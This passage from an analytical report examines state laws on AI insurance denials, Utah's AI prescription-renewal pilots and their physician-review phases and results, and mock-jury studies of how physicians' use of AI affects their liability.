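Several states have passed laws against the practice alleged in this case. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision. Texas bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

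These laws protect a physician's role in the decision, but usually not the treating physician's. The insurer's physician can still refuse nursing care that the treating physician ordered. The insurer's physician may also approve a model's suggestion after only a glance, and then has formal authority without effective control. Arizona's requirement of an individual review addresses this more directly than a rule about who signs, but regulators would need to know how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the model.

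The laws would also do little for the patients suing UnitedHealth, because they had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under federal rules that override most state insurance law. Those rules also require a qualified health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity, but it is again unclear how much the reviewer contributes.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal

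Utah is testing the opposite approach by letting software authorise prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

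*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs. Many are low-risk, such as vitamins and allergy tablets, but the agreement's list also includes the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physicians' review in three phases:

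| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Physicians also handle the cases the software refers to them, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review. In the third phase, though, no physician would look at most renewals. A prescription could still carry the name of a physician who never saw it. The state's licensing division agrees not to discipline clinicians for being the named prescriber in such cases if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing.

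Checking a small sample makes rare errors easy to miss. If the software wrongly renewed one prescription in 200 and handled 1,000 a month, five patients would be affected each month, but a 5% sample would include at least one of the errors in only about 22% of months.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that a physician reassesses the patient at each refill, and that without this reassessment some patients would stay on outdated or unsuitable drugs for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That answers the objection only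 for the first phase, and the purpose of the pilot is the other two phases.

Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than current practice, and the board is comparing it with a standard that busy physicians often fail to meet. A fair test would compare the software with ordinary renewals and count missed side effects, unsuitable drugs and gaps in treatment in both cases.

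### What the Utah results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

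The 91% is the more informative figure because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had questioned the AI's recommendation. The second review could therefore raise the rate of agreement but not lower it, even though a second reviewer might have objected to some of the cases in the 91%.

Both figures depend on what the software asked, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information it had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewing physician could easily miss the symptom too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, lists improved requirements for such records among the changes to the pilot.

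The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between physicians and the AI does not by itself show that the AI is safe. This seems right, since physicians sometimes accept wrong advice, and a physician who has just read the AI's recommendation is not an independent check on it.

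When the software declined to renew, physicians thought it was right in 69% of the clinical cases and too cautious in the other 31%. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the software to approve more renewals. Fewer patients would wait for a physician, but the system that eventually works without physicians would be less cautious than the one they tested. Any such change should therefore restart the count of 250 patients.

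About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Few incidents would be expected in such a small trial. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After seven months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance.

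Utah has approved more pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports agreements with two large health systems and a role for third-party evaluators. One new pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI starts treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that software from Nolla Health examines a patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams or gels. Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% each month. The state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute, since the drugs carry little risk and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

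### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

A patient who sues for malpractice in the US generally has to show that the physician's care fell below that of a reasonably careful physician and that this harmed the patient. Few verdicts address physicians' use of AI, so researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

In March 2026, *Nature Health* published a mock-jury study in which 282 participants judged a radiologist whose AI had flagged a scan. About 75% found that she had breached her duty when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If about half of the participants judged each version, the confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

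Participants may have taken the radiologist's first reading as evidence that she had thought for herself. If so, it would protect her in court whether or not it made her more accurate. Evidence from the diagnostic experiments is mixed on whether forming an opinion first improves accuracy. A second reading also takes time, which a hospital may not allow. The hospital usually decides how radiologists work with the software, so it would be unfair for the radiologist alone to bear the consequences of that choice.

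In an older experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. Accepting the advice protected the physician when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care and giving standard care instead offered no similar protection.

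### Following advice to avoid blame

A physician who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow advice she doubts. If the patient is then harmed, she can at least say that she did what the software recommended, whereas if she had overridden it, the record would show that she went against its recommendation.

Suppose that a wrong decision harms the patient equally in either case, and that he then wins a lawsuit 75% of the time if she overrode correct advice and 50% of the time if she followed wrong advice. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, following it is legally safer whenever

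p × 0.50 < (1 − p) × 0.75,

that is, whenever *p* is below 60%. But the patient is better off if she overrides it whenever *p* is above 50%. Between 50% and 60%, she protects herself by following advice that she thinks is probably wrong. The larger the difference between the two chances of losing, the wider this range becomes.

Liability can also discourage physicians from using an AI system where it might improve on current practice. Courts usually compare a physician with her peers, so following unusual advice is legally risky even when it is better than standard care. This risk also protects patients from untested treatments. If most physicians come to use a particular system, however, ignoring it may begin to look careless.

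Hospitals could reduce the pressure to follow doubtful advice by giving physicians an easy way to record why they overrode it. For example, a note that the patient was already swollen with fluid would help a court judge the decision. But if every override requires a long justification while accepting takes one click, physicians have another reason to accept the advice.

Mock-jury studies cannot predict how often physicians would lose real cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides, and they decide together. If 12 people with the views in the *Nature Health* study voted independently, a majority would find a breach in about 95% of juries when the radiologist read the scan once and in about 47% when she read it twice. The gap between the two scenarios would be more than twice as large for juries as for individuals, though discussion could widen or narrow it. A patient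 must also prove that the breach caused the harm, which is especially difficult for a sepsis dose when nobody knows how he would have fared on a different one.

Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Physicians' treatment decisions may therefore depend more on what they, their insurers and their hospitals expect a jury to do than on actual verdicts.
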